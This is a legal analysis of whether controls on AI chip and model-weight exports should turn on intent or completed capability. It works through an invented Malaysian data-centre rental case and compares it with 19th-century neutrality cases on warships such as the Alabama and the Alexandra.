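# Intent or Completed Capability: Legal Triggers for Controlling AI Chip and Model-Weight Transfers

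## The question and the legal terms

Export control law governs which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and what the recipients may do with them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for civilian goods and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict the processors that companies use to train artificial intelligence, with China as the chief concern.

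Anyone drafting a rule to control transfers of AI chips or model weights must choose which fact triggers it. The trigger can be what a party intends to do or knows someone else will do, or it can be a technical fact such as the speed of a chip, the size of a computing cluster or the existence of a trained model. The choice determines how early the authorities can intervene and what they must prove when they do.

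### An invented case

A reseller in California sells 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a Malaysian company that operates a data centre in Johor. A Singapore shell company, owned and funded by a laboratory in Beijing, rents the whole installation. The laboratory's engineers log in from China, train a model and copy it back to China. The chips never enter China, and nobody applies for a licence.

| Stage | Month | What happens | What exists afterwards |
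|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | January | The laboratory and the shell company's director settle the plan | A plan |
| Order | February | The shell company promises to rent the capacity, and the operator orders the chips | A contract of sale |
| Shipment | March | The chips fly from California to Malaysia | Chips abroad |
| Installation | April | The operator racks the chips and switches them on | A working cluster |
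| Rental | May | The shell company takes all the capacity and hands the laboratory the logins | Computing power at the laboratory's disposal |
| Training run | June to August | The laboratory trains its model | A model on disks in Johor |
| Copying of weights | September | The laboratory downloads the model | A model in Beijing |

Most of the legal differences depend on what the reseller and the operator know, which can vary. The reseller may take part in the January conversation, or it may never have heard of the laboratory.

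The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that a 2023 rule kept companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips, but that they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) describes Chinese firms leasing capacity in South-East Asia. The US government responded on 24 November 2026 by adding Singapore-based Megaspeed International and six related entities to its trade blacklist. One of them, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. This claim rests only on a New York Times report, cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

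### Chips, training and weights

An H200 is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A model starts as an architecture, a mathematical structure containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, chips run data through this structure and adjust the numbers until the output improves. The adjusted numbers are the model weights. Together, the weights and architecture make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) explains in a footnote.

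The physical differences between chips, computing power and model weights matter more legally than the mathematics. Chips are objects that customs officers can count and courts can order someone to forfeit. Computing power has no location that a customs officer could inspect, because its user may be in a different country from the machine. Weights are a file, so copying them to Beijing leaves the original in Johor, and seizing the chips in October would not recover the copy.

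Holding weights also differs from using a model that someone else runs, because an ordinary user receives answers to questions without seeing the weights. This distinction came into dispute in June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Harvard Law Review argued that answering questions releases no technology, but that giving access to the weights probably does. The laboratory in the invented case ends up with the weights.

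### Exports, transfers and licences

BIS defines the terms for moving an item in *Part 734* of the EAR, which covers the regulations' scope. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so the March flight is one. A stopover in Singapore would not change that, since goods in transit count as exports to their destination. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the operator sold twenty servers on to a buyer in Shenzhen, it would be reexporting them from Malaysia to China. A *transfer (in-country)* is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. A *deemed export* occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

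The rental in May fits these categories poorly because the chips stay in their racks. BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the EAR. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use now counts as a transfer (in-country), according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The firm considers it unclear whether ECRA gives BIS the authority for all of this. The copying in September looks like a reexport, but the reexport rules apply only to items subject to the EAR. Until November, a paragraph in the regulations made certain weights trained abroad on controlled chips subject to the EAR. The new rule removed both that paragraph and the control list's entry for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*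 (2026).

An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it, but a *licence requirement* arises only if another provision imposes one because of the item, its destination, its user or its use. Several such provisions apply to the invented case.

The March shipment needs a licence because of its destination alone. Since November 2026, advanced chips bound for Malaysia have needed a licence regardless of their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A separate requirement depends on the customer. It covers chips for companies whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's, are in Macau or in a country under US arms embargo, such as China. The regulations list the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, so this report calls such a company a "D:5 company". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's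 new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences under it, but did not require bona fide data centres to stop using chips they already had. BIS now maintains that the requirement has always covered chips whose exclusive or primary remote user is a D:5 company, a claim the National Law Review openly disbelieves. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) describes the claim as a threat to the practice of renting whole servers to Chinese customers, which is what the shell company arranges.

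The November rule added a licence requirement tied to use. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives D:5 companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the BIS measure of computing power summed over a group of chips. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 1,000 chips in Johor are well above that threshold.

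These provisions are formally licence requirements rather than bans. An exporter may apply for a licence, and BIS may grant it. The law forbids exporting without applying or after BIS has refused. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### A breach and a crime

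Going ahead without a licence is a breach but not necessarily a crime. ECRA makes it unlawful to violate the regulations, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. This basic prohibition, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, specifies no mental state. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty for each violation. The criminal paragraph of the same section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, applies only to a person who acts "willfully" and carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

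Suppose the reseller honestly but wrongly believes that the Johor operator belongs to an American group, and files its monthly reports. It has still shipped without a required licence. BIS could seek a civil penalty under strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or knowledge, but prosecutors would have no basis for a criminal case. If the reseller had known the truth and forged paperwork naming a false parent company, it would be exposed to both a civil penalty and criminal prosecution.

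Enforcement divides in the same way. BIS handles civil cases and the Department of Justice handles criminal ones, often side by side. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) gives an example of each. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle with BIS after its subsidiary in China transferred chip-making items within China to a factory on the US blacklist. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people over AI chips sent to China, alleging false export papers and fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged lies matter to the criminal case as evidence of the defendants' state of mind.

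### The ladder of mental states

Between full purpose and complete innocence lie several grades, and the reseller can stand on any of them.

The reseller acts with *purpose*, the highest level, if it wants the laboratory to have the computing power, perhaps because it owns a share in the model. It has *knowledge*, the next level down, if it cares only about its margin but someone has told it who will be logging in. Near-certainty can be enough for knowledge, since the EAR's definition includes awareness of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The reseller has *reason to know*, the level below that, if it has drawn no conclusion but has the relevant facts, for example that the deposit came from a bank in Beijing and the tenant has no website and no staff.

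*Negligence* differs from reason to know in that the seller may have no information pointing to a problem. The reseller is negligent if it never asked who the tenant was when a careful seller would have. One of the duties in ECRA uses this standard, requiring notice of changed facts once information would alert a "reasonably prudent person" to them. The lowest level requires *no mental state* at all, as with the licence requirement for Malaysia.

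The mental-state standards are less separate in practice than on paper. Under the November rule, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, Holland & Knight reads the law as presuming that the supplier knows. On this reading, the law treats ignorance that would once have been negligence at most as knowledge. "Willfully" does not fit neatly among these standards either, because it concerns, roughly, whether a person knew that the conduct was unlawful. A reseller could therefore know exactly who would use the chips and still dispute that it acted wilfully.

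Attempt and conspiracy belong near the top of the ladder and near the start of the timeline. They are inchoate offences, complete before the harm they aim at. A conspiracy is an agreement to break the law, so it can exist in January, before anyone has ordered a chip. Some conspiracy statutes also require one of the parties to take a step towards the goal, and the February order would be such a step. An attempt requires conduct beyond mere preparation, usually called a "substantial step" in American law. Talk in January is not enough, but placing an order in February under a false end user's name might be, and shipping crates that customs officers stop on the tarmac in March almost certainly would be. An innocent reseller commits neither offence, but the laboratory and the shell company can conspire without its help. Under the statute's wording, they may also have "caused" the reseller's unlicensed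 export.

### Whose intent, and which capability

When people say that a rule depends on intent, they may mean the supplier's own purpose or the recipient's planned use, and one can exist without the other. In the version with the innocent reseller, the laboratory has a plan but the supplier has no guilty purpose. In an undercover investigation, an agent might pose as the laboratory's buyer and the reseller might agree to help. The reseller's guilty purpose is then clear, even though no laboratory exists and no model will be trained. A rule about the supplier's purpose would cover this sale, but a rule about the recipient's actual plans would not.

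An end-use control (a licence requirement that depends on what the item will be used for, or by whom) concerns the recipient's plan but binds the supplier through what the supplier knows of it. Under the new data-centre rule, knowledge counts "at the time of the transaction", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If an honest tenant had been waiting for the chips in March and the shell company replaced it in May, the March shipment would not breach that rule, though it would still need the licence for Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the requirement when the use of their capacity changes, so the operator would need authorisation in May.

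"Completed capability" is looser still. It can mean that:

- the item meets a technical specification, which an H200 does in its box in California before anyone has ordered it;
- the transfer has happened, which is true from March;
- the cluster has passed a certain size, which is true of the machines in April but of the laboratory's share of them only in May;
- the model exists, in Johor from the end of August and in Beijing from September.

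Only the last three describe a capability that now exists somewhere new. The chip's specification is also a capability trigger, because it sets a threshold that applies regardless of intent, but it doesn't require anything to have been completed.

A pure intent rule would forbid anyone to plan the supply of large-scale computing power to a D:5 company. The planners would break it in January, and an investigator who read the messages between the laboratory and the shell company could act before the reseller had heard of the order. A pure completion rule would forbid a D:5 company to have such computing power at its disposal, and nobody would break it until May. If the rule instead forbade possession of the trained model, nobody would break it until September, when the copy would be out of reach. If customs officers turned the shipment back in March, nobody would ever break the completion rule,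 although the planners would have broken the intent rule two months earlier.

The completion rule can also have the advantage. Suppose the Singapore company is a genuine start-up that rents the cluster in May for its own work, and the laboratory buys the company in July, midway through the training run, without considering export law. There was no plan to discover in January. But the laboratory controls 1,000 H200s from the day of the purchase, and the completion rule applies that day without any inquiry into intent.

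Most of the law in force falls between these pure forms. The licence requirement for Malaysia depends on the chip's capability and destination, whatever the purpose, yet it applies at the March shipment, two months before the laboratory can use any of the processors. A capability trigger can therefore apply early if it is tied to an ingredient, such as the chip, rather than to the completed capability.

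## Arming ships for foreign wars: the first cases

Legislators and judges first had to choose between purpose and capability as a legal trigger when they dealt with warships. Neutrality law sets out what a state that stays out of a war owes to the states fighting it, the belligerents. Merchants in a neutral country could sell weapons to either side, but their government could not let either side use its harbours as a base for sending out warships. A warship that a private yard builds for a foreign customer is hard to classify under these rules, because it is merchandise while it is in the harbour but may be fighting a week later.

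### The two statutes

Congress passed the first American statute in 1794, when France was recruiting privateers in American ports. A privateer was a private ship with a government's commission, or written authority, to capture enemy vessels. In *The United States v. Guinet, et al*, a Pennsylvania circuit court case of 1795, prosecutors used the new Act against two men over the fitting out and arming of *Les Jumeaux* at Philadelphia for French service against Britain. Congress re-enacted the offence in 1818, and it survives as section 962 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It has four elements:

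- a person furnishes, fits out or arms a vessel, or attempts to do so;
- the person acts within the United States;
- the person intends the vessel to serve a foreign ruler, state, colony, district or people;
- the intended service is to cruise or commit hostilities against a state or people with which the United States is at peace.

The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. The ship, its gear and its stores are forfeited, and half the proceeds go to the informer. The section requires a forbidden purpose but no minimum number of guns, so it can cover a fishing boat but not a frigate that lacks that purpose. The beneficiary need not be a state. According to the headnote OpenJurist prints for *The Three Friends*, an 1897 Supreme Court case, "people" includes insurgents whom the United States has not recognised as belligerents.

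The British counterpart was section 7 of the Foreign Enlistment Act 1819, set out in the report of the Court of Exchequer case *Attorney General v Sillim and Others Claiming the "Alexandra"*. It prohibited equipping, furnishing, fitting out or arming a ship without a royal licence "with intent or in order that" it should enter a foreign power's service for war. It also prohibited attempting, procuring or knowingly assisting in any of these acts. Neither country's law listed "build" among the prohibited acts, and the omission later mattered a great deal at Liverpool.

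### An armed ship sold abroad

The Supreme Court case *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822, reproduced on Justia) began when the Spanish consul at Norfolk claimed 89 bales of cochineal, two bales of jalap and a box of vanilla that the warship *Independencia* had taken from two Spanish ships. The consul argued that the goods should be returned to their Spanish owners because Americans had unlawfully created the warship.

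The *Independencia* was originally a Baltimore privateer. In January 1816 its new owners, also of Baltimore, loaded it with munitions, kept twelve of its old guns aboard and sent it to Buenos Aires, which was fighting Spain for independence. They claimed it was bound for the north-west coast of America. They gave their commercial agent on board written authority to sell the ship to the Buenos Aires government if he could get a suitable price. The captain, James Chaytor, and two other men bought it there. By May it was flying the Buenos Aires flag as a public warship, with most of its old crew.

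Justice Joseph Story dismissed the complaint about this first voyage in a few sentences. He wrote that nothing in American law or the law of nations forbade citizens to send armed vessels to foreign ports for sale. It was "a commercial adventure which no nation is bound to prohibit". The owners' only risk was commercial, since a Spanish warship could have confiscated the vessel on the way. They had broken no law by sending an armed ship from an American port to a belligerent's capital, because they intended to sell it.

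Story made this depend on a genuine sale, and said that nothing in the evidence contradicted one. That was generous, because the buyer had commanded the ship on the way out, his family had never left Baltimore, and nobody produced a bill of sale to the government whose flag the ship flew. Even Story mentioned the suspicion of "a lurking American interest". The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in *The Gran Para*, decided the same year. Under that decision, owners who had equipped a ship from the start for the cruise on which it made its captures could not escape liability by ending its voyage merely for show.

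The Spanish owners still won, because Chaytor had added men and a second vessel in Baltimore. The *Independencia* returned there for repairs in October 1816 and took on about thirty men. Chaytor also acquired the *Altravida*, mounted some of its guns, put about twenty-five men aboard and used it as a tender. The Court held that he had unlawfully increased the force of a belligerent's warship in a neutral port, and that the owners of anything captured on the cruise that followed could recover it. The illegality did not affect captures made after that cruise ended.

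Enlisting thirty sailors had a legal effect that carrying twelve guns had not, because by the time the men signed on, the ship was in a belligerent's service and about to hunt Spanish vessels. In January 1816 it had still been looking for a buyer. The Court's handling of proof also favoured the Spanish side. It required proof of a neutrality violation beyond all reasonable doubt, but after Chaytor's own witnesses had admitted the enlistments, it left him to show that the men were lawful recruits. He produced neither the muster roll nor any officer as a witness, and the Court inferred that the enlistments were unlawful.

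### An unarmed ship with a plan

Ten years later the Court faced the opposite facts. In 1827 Henry Armstrong and John D. Quincy supervised the refitting of a small Baltimore pilot boat, the *Bolivar*, with oversized masts and sails and a port for a gun. The owners gave a bond that the vessel would commit no hostilities. It sailed in September for St Thomas, in the Caribbean, carrying a gun carriage, a box of muskets and thirteen kegs of gunpowder. Armstrong had told a witness that he had paid $800 for a commission from an agent of Buenos Aires, then at war with Brazil, but he lacked the money to arm the ship. The ship became a privateer at St Thomas. Quincy took command and captured several vessels, and one of them, with its cargo, brought the crew $35,000.

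The trial judges disagreed on what to tell the jury and sent their questions to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *United States v. John D. Quincy* (1832), the justices first held that the *Bolivar* did not have to be armed, or even fit to fight, when it left Baltimore. The Act of 1818 punished the principal actors for fitting out "and" arming a ship, but those "knowingly concerned" for fitting out "or" arming it. Quincy's lawyers argued that an assistant could hardly be guilty where his principal was not, so both offences required an armed ship. The justices replied that the indictment followed the words for assistants, and that the Act in any case punished attempts by principals, which must include something short of a complete warship.

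In support of this reading, counsel for the government had argued that if the offence required a finished warship, anyone could evade the Act by leaving a trivial piece of equipment to be added abroad. He cited *Guinet*, where, by his account, the court had convicted even though the ship never went on a cruise.

The second question was how firm the plan had to be. The Court granted instructions to both sides, each assuming different facts. If Armstrong left Baltimore with only a wish to go privateering, and would decide in the West Indies once he knew whether he could raise money, Quincy was not guilty. If the intention was already settled, Quincy was guilty, even though the plan would fail without the money. The intention had to be "fixed" and formed before the ship left the United States. The Court added that later failure would not undo an offence already complete.

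That distinction is clear in principle but leaves much to the jury, which had to choose between "intention" and "wish" based on the testimony of a witness who reported that Armstrong had used both words. The evidence that Armstrong lacked money could show that he had not yet decided what to do, or that he had decided and only needed the funds.

Later critics found the combined result of the two American decisions absurd. A Baltimore merchant could lawfully send out a fully armed ship to look for a buyer, but committed a crime by sending out a half-finished one already intended for a particular war. This result follows from an intent trigger, which gives more weight to the seller's plan than to the state of the goods. The U.S. Code (1940) still had "fits out and arms", the wording that Quincy's lawyers had exploited. Congress replaced it in the 1948 revision with "furnishes, fits out, arms",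 a change that the official note calls minor.

### The *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, the Confederate states had few shipyards, so they sent agents to neutral Britain. One of them, Captain James Bulloch, contracted with the Laird yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, for a fast cruiser, known at the yard as number 290. Harrison (2022), in *Modern international arbitration*, writes that it was ostensibly a Spanish cargo ship, but according to an older history in Distant Reader, nobody hid its purpose. Both may be right, since the paperwork could have carried a cover story even if people at the docks knew what the ship was for.

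The yard launched the ship on 15 May 1862. Thomas Dudley, the US consul at Liverpool, collected evidence of its destination and passed it to Charles Francis Adams, the US minister in London. On 23 June Adams asked Earl Russell, the foreign secretary, either to stop the ship or to establish that its purpose was peaceful. The government's lawyers considered the papers for weeks. At the end of July, before the order to detain it arrived, the ship left without guns on what looked like a trial run and did not return.

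The cruiser steamed to the waters off Terceira, in the Azores. Two other vessels from Britain, the *Agrippina* and the *Bahama*, brought it the arms and equipment it lacked, and it entered service as the *Alabama*.

A lawyer who looked at each voyage separately could have found nothing wrong with any of them. The cruiser had no weapons while it was in British waters, and the supply ships carried arms as freight, which was ordinary trade. American judges later confirmed that carrying arms as freight was lawful under their own statute in the case of the *Itata*, a ship that had loaded arms for insurgents abroad. The OpenJurist summary explains that arms carried as cargo are not part of a ship's own "fitting out". The cruiser became what the law forbade, an armed Confederate warship, only off the Azores, where British customs officers had no authority. Under *Quincy*'s reasoning, the builders'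 side would still have committed an offence at Liverpool if someone with a fixed plan for the ship's use had equipped it there, but British judges had yet to settle what "equip" meant.

### The *Alexandra* and the meaning of "equip"

In 1863, customs officers seized another Liverpool vessel, the *Alexandra*, before it was finished. The Crown sought its forfeiture in an information of ninety-eight counts, and Chief Baron Pollock, the senior judge of the Court of Exchequer, presided over the trial. There was evidence that the ship was for the Confederates and that its builders had designed it to be fitted with military equipment.

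According to an article of the period reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, Pollock told the jury that there was no breach if the object was to build a ship "in compliance with a contract" and leave the buyers to use it as they thought fit. It was different if the object was to equip and arm the vessel at Liverpool. The jury found for the owners. Pollock had in effect taken the freedom that Story allowed for a ship sent abroad in search of a buyer and extended it to a ship made to order, although a builder filling a belligerent's order already knows the customer.

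The Crown asked for a new trial on the ground that Pollock had misdirected the jury, and the four barons of the Exchequer divided evenly. The Spectator's *The Judgment in the "Alexandra" Case*, an article openly on the Crown's side, carefully explains where they disagreed. Despite the split, they agreed that equipping came after building, and none accepted the Attorney-General's suggestion that "fit out" might include construction. They also agreed that somebody had to intend to complete the equipping in Britain, and that the equipment had to help the ship serve its warlike purpose, so painting a name on the stern would be no offence.

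The judges disagreed about equipment that could serve either a merchant ship or a warship. Suppose a man fits a mainsail at Liverpool, and he and his customer both intend it to help a warship pursue other vessels. Barons Channell and Pigott thought that was enough for an offence, because the equipment was capable of warlike use and there was proof that the parties intended it. Pollock and Baron Bramwell thought it was not, because the equipment fitted in Britain had to be such that "by means of it the vessel can commit hostilities". Their reading added a capability trigger to an offence that already required intent.

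Bramwell's side objected that, on Channell's reading, a yard could sell a complete, armed warship from stock but could not supply harmless rigging to a belligerent's order, an oddity already visible in the American cases. The Spectator answered that the alternative was far worse, because a shipbuilder could finish everything except the guns, send the vessel just beyond the three-mile limit of British waters and have a second ship from the same port bring the armament out. The *Alabama* had done nearly that eighteen months earlier. Channell also had the better textual argument, since section 7 contained nothing about the ship being ready to fight on leaving port. But the Pollock reading had one practical merit that its critics overlooked. A shipbuilder or customs officer could apply it by looking at the ship, without knowing what anyone planned.

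Channell did not think the line between building and equipping was sharp either. He remarked that strengthening a ship's frame against ice would count as equipping it for the Arctic, so even work on the hull might be equipment. The Spectator picked out this passage on 16 January 1864. On that view, a designer could not keep a warship's warlike features from counting as equipment by building them into its structure.

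The junior baron withdrew his judgment to break the deadlock, so the verdict stood. The Crown then tried to appeal. Pollock and the Attorney-General could not agree on what the jury had heard, which ruled out the usual route, so the Exchequer made new rules that allowed an appeal in pending cases. A higher court, the Exchequer Chamber, rejected the appeal by four votes to three because the barons had no power to create one, according to the Times reports that Adams forwarded to Washington in *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*. The House of Lords heard argument in March 1864 and upheld that decision in April, so no appeal court ever ruled on the mainsail. The Spectator reported that Mr Justice Crompton, addressing a grand jury that same month about another Confederate ship, the *Rappahannock*, said he was disposed to agree with Channell, but a remark to a grand jury could not settle the law.

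### The Laird rams

The government had meanwhile acted without waiting for the judges. In 1863 the Lairds were building two ironclads with gun turrets and iron rams at the bow. On paper a French firm was buying them for the ruler of Egypt, but the Americans were sure the Confederacy was the true owner, and Adams warned Russell that letting them sail would mean war. In September Russell ordered the authorities to hold the ships, and in October they formally seized them.

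The purpose of these ships was obvious, but the Crown would have had to prove who would own them, and it had just lost a jury verdict on similar evidence. In 1864 it avoided a trial by buying both rams for the Royal Navy, which kept them out of the war at public expense but left the law as uncertain as before.

### "Due diligence" and the Geneva award

After the war the United States demanded compensation for the merchant ships that the *Alabama* and other British-built cruisers had taken. In 1871 the two governments agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators, who were to apply three rules set out in Trans-Lex's *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)*. The first rule required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to prevent anyone from fitting out, arming or equipping a vessel in its territory if it had "reasonable ground to believe" that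 the vessel would make war on a friendly power. The government also had to use the same diligence to stop such a vessel from leaving if it had been specially adapted there, "in whole or in part", for warlike use. The other two rules covered belligerents' use of neutral ports as bases and a neutral's duty of diligence in policing its own waters.

The words "in part" meant that a government could no longer rely on Pollock's reading and wait until a ship was armed before acting. The rule also moved the mental element from the shipbuilder to the government, which had to act on what it had reason to believe, even if it could not convict anyone.

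Britain accepted the rules for the arbitration and the future but denied that they had been law in the 1860s. At Geneva it argued, in a passage printed by The Gazette, that despite disagreement among its own judges it had always undertaken to seize offending ships before they left, if the evidence gave reasonable ground under British law. The tribunal did not accept this as an excuse, holding in its award that a government could not justify a lack of diligence by pleading insufficient legal powers.

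The tribunal's decision of 14 September 1872, which Adams, Sclopis and colleagues set out in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, depended on what British officials could have known and when.

| Ship | How it left Britain | Where it became a warship | Finding against Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | From Liverpool as "290", after repeated US warnings | Off Terceira, Azores | Liable; all five arbitrators agreed |
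| *Florida* | From Liverpool as the *Oreto*, after repeated US warnings | Green Cay, after a stay at Nassau | Liable, by four votes to one |
| *Shenandoah* | From London as the merchant ship *Sea King* | Near Madeira | Not liable for the departure; liable, by three to two, for captures after it left Melbourne, where it had secretly recruited men |

The *Shenandoah* shows the limits of the duty. Like the other two cruisers, it became a warship abroad, but it had previously been a trading steamer, the *Sea King*. In a later prosecution over the ship, the solicitor general said that it had already made a voyage to China, according to another dispatch from Adams to Seward. The arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence in letting it go. Since all three ships reached completed capability abroad, the information available before they sailed explains why Britain was liable in the other two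 cases but not in this one.

The arbitrators also addressed the trick of finishing the ship elsewhere. According to the text printed in The London Gazette, they held that the final step, which completes the offence, could not absolve the offender, and that a later commission from the Confederate government did not erase the violation. They required neutrals to exercise diligence in exact proportion to the risk that a failure would pose to a belligerent. The tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold but refused to add the US Navy's costs of chasing the cruisers or the profits that shipowners might have earned.

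The award is weaker evidence of general international law than its fame suggests. The parties agreed on the decisive rules after the events in dispute, and only one of them thought those rules were already law. Adams, who had sent the original warnings as minister, was one of the arbitrators, and the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign the award.

### Repairing the statutes

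Parliament had already rewritten its own law. The Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 made three changes, each of which answers a difficulty from the 1860s.

Section 8 made it an offence to build, agree to build, equip or despatch a ship for the military or naval service of a foreign state at war with a friendly one. The builder need only know, or have "reasonable cause to believe", that the ship will be used this way, which turns an intent trigger into a knowledge trigger. Because building is now an offence, it no longer matters where the hull ends and the equipment begins. Under the proviso, which The Gazette reprints, a builder who signed the contract before the war began escapes the penalties by notifying the government as soon as it proclaims neutrality and giving security that the ship will not leave without a licence before the war is over.

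Under section 9, if a belligerent ordered, paid for or received the ship and then used it in its forces, the court presumes that the builder made it for that use, and the builder must prove that he did not know. Because this presumption applies only after the ship has been used, it can help to prosecute the builder of another *Alabama* but cannot stop the ship from sailing. To prevent a sailing, section 23 allows a Secretary of State to have a ship seized and held if there is reasonable and probable cause to believe that it is about to leave in breach of the Act. The owner can go to court for its release but must show that no breach was in prospect, and can recover damages if there was never reasonable cause for the detention.

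One of the first cases under the new Act involved an unarmed steam tug. During the Franco-Prussian War, a French naval crew was taking a captured ship home when bad weather drove it into British waters. The French consul at Dover hired the tug to tow the ship to Dunkirk. In *Dyke v Elliott (The 'Gauntlet')*, the Admiralty judge held that the tug had not been in France's naval service and dismissed the Crown's claim to forfeit it. The Privy Council reversed him in 1872, holding that the towing job was naval service and breached the Act.

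American law acquired similar tools in 1917, for wars in which the United States is neutral. Section 963 of Title 18 allows the President to detain a ship "manifestly built for warlike purposes" until its owner proves that it will neither commit hostilities against a friendly state nor pass to a belligerent within US jurisdiction or on the high seas. The ship's visible capability justifies the detention, and the burden of proof shifts to the owner, as it does in a comparable way under today's chip rules. Taking such a ship out in violation of the section carries up to ten years in prison, compared with three for the older intent offence. *18 USC 964* bars anyone from sending out a warship under an agreement to deliver it to a belligerent, or with reasonable cause to believe that it will serve one. The Baltimore owners who told their agent to sell to Buenos Aires would have had much more trouble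 under that section than they had before Story.

Hague Convention XIII of 1907, on neutrality in naval war, turned the Washington rule into a general treaty obligation. Under Article 8, a neutral government must use "the means at its disposal" to prevent the fitting out or arming of a vessel that it has reason to believe will fight a friendly power. It must be equally vigilant in preventing the departure of such a vessel if it was adapted, wholly or partly, within its territory for use in war. This standard is less demanding than "due diligence", which the Geneva arbitrators had interpreted so broadly that it covered powers Britain did not have. Article 7 preserves the older rule that a neutral need not prevent its merchants from exporting arms to either side.

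### Goods finished abroad

The comparison with AI chips is this report's own. Two ideas carry over to a buyer who imports the components of a forbidden computing cluster and assembles it in a third country. Under *Quincy*, a supplier with a settled plan commits the offence when the unfinished goods leave, although modern attempt law demands more than the "any effort" that satisfied the Court in 1832. The Treaty of Washington and the Geneva arbitration add the principle that authorities must act on partial preparation at home when they have grounds to believe the rest is intended. The comparison is limited because neutrality law presupposes a war between other states, or at least hostilities against a friendly one, and a neutral government that owes duties to both sides. The United States restricts chips for its own security, in peacetime, and renting processors to a laboratory in Beijing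 is not an act of war. Dudley and the Liverpool customs officers could also infer something about a ship's purpose from a gun port or an iron ram, whereas an H200 bound for a permitted customer is identical to one bound for a forbidden customer, so a prosecutor would have to find the plan in messages, payments and contracts.

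## When an export crime is complete in US law

A prosecutor who finds such a plan today can choose among several offences, and most of them are complete before the goods leave the country. The main list is in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. 4819, which is part of ECRA. It names ten unlawful acts, and six of them matter for the Johor case:

- doing what the export rules prohibit, such as exporting without a required licence;
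- causing, aiding, inducing or permitting someone else's violation;
- soliciting or attempting a violation;
- conspiring or acting in concert to bring one about;
- ordering, buying, storing, selling, financing or moving an item, or negotiating to facilitate this, while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended;
- taking any action "with intent to evade" the rules.

Of these six offences, only evasion and dealing with knowledge specify a state of mind. The dealing offence doesn't require a completed violation. A buyer commits it when he buys goods knowing that someone intends to export them unlawfully.

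A person convicted of a wilful violation can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. The person also forfeits the goods, including any that were only intended for export, and can lose eligibility to export for up to ten years.

The statute sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation, and Stony Brook University lists it as $308,901 for 2021–22. For AI chips the transaction value matters far more. If we assume the 1,000 H200s cost $30,000 each, the sale is worth $30 million and the maximum penalty is $60 million. BIS can also revoke the violator's licences or bar it from exporting.

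### Knowing that the conduct is unlawful

Section 4819 does not define "willfully". The usual meaning comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan used straw purchasers in Ohio to acquire pistols that he could not have bought himself. He assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and he resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. He had no federal dealer's licence, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew of the licensing law.

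Six of the nine justices held that prosecutors did not need to prove that the defendant knew which law he was breaking. "Knowingly" in a criminal statute normally means knowing the facts. "Willfully" also requires the defendant to know that the conduct is unlawful. The Court had required more in some tax and currency-reporting cases because those technical rules could catch people who believed they were doing nothing wrong. It saw no such danger for a man who already knew that he was breaking the law.

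In *USA v. Seyed Mousavi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the stricter test to the embargo on Iran. (A circuit is a region with its own federal court of appeals, whose rulings bind only the trial courts there.) Defendants have argued that the test should cover export rules because they are at least as technical as tax rules. Mousavi had agreed, for $50,000, to help a Kuwaiti company bid for a mobile-phone licence and set up a bank in Iran. The court required proof that he knew he was acting unlawfully, but not that he knew about the licensing rules. The jury could infer his knowledge from the fact that he left the Kuwaiti income off his tax return. It could also consider that his travel business had to obtain Iranian visas through the Pakistani embassy because of the embargo.

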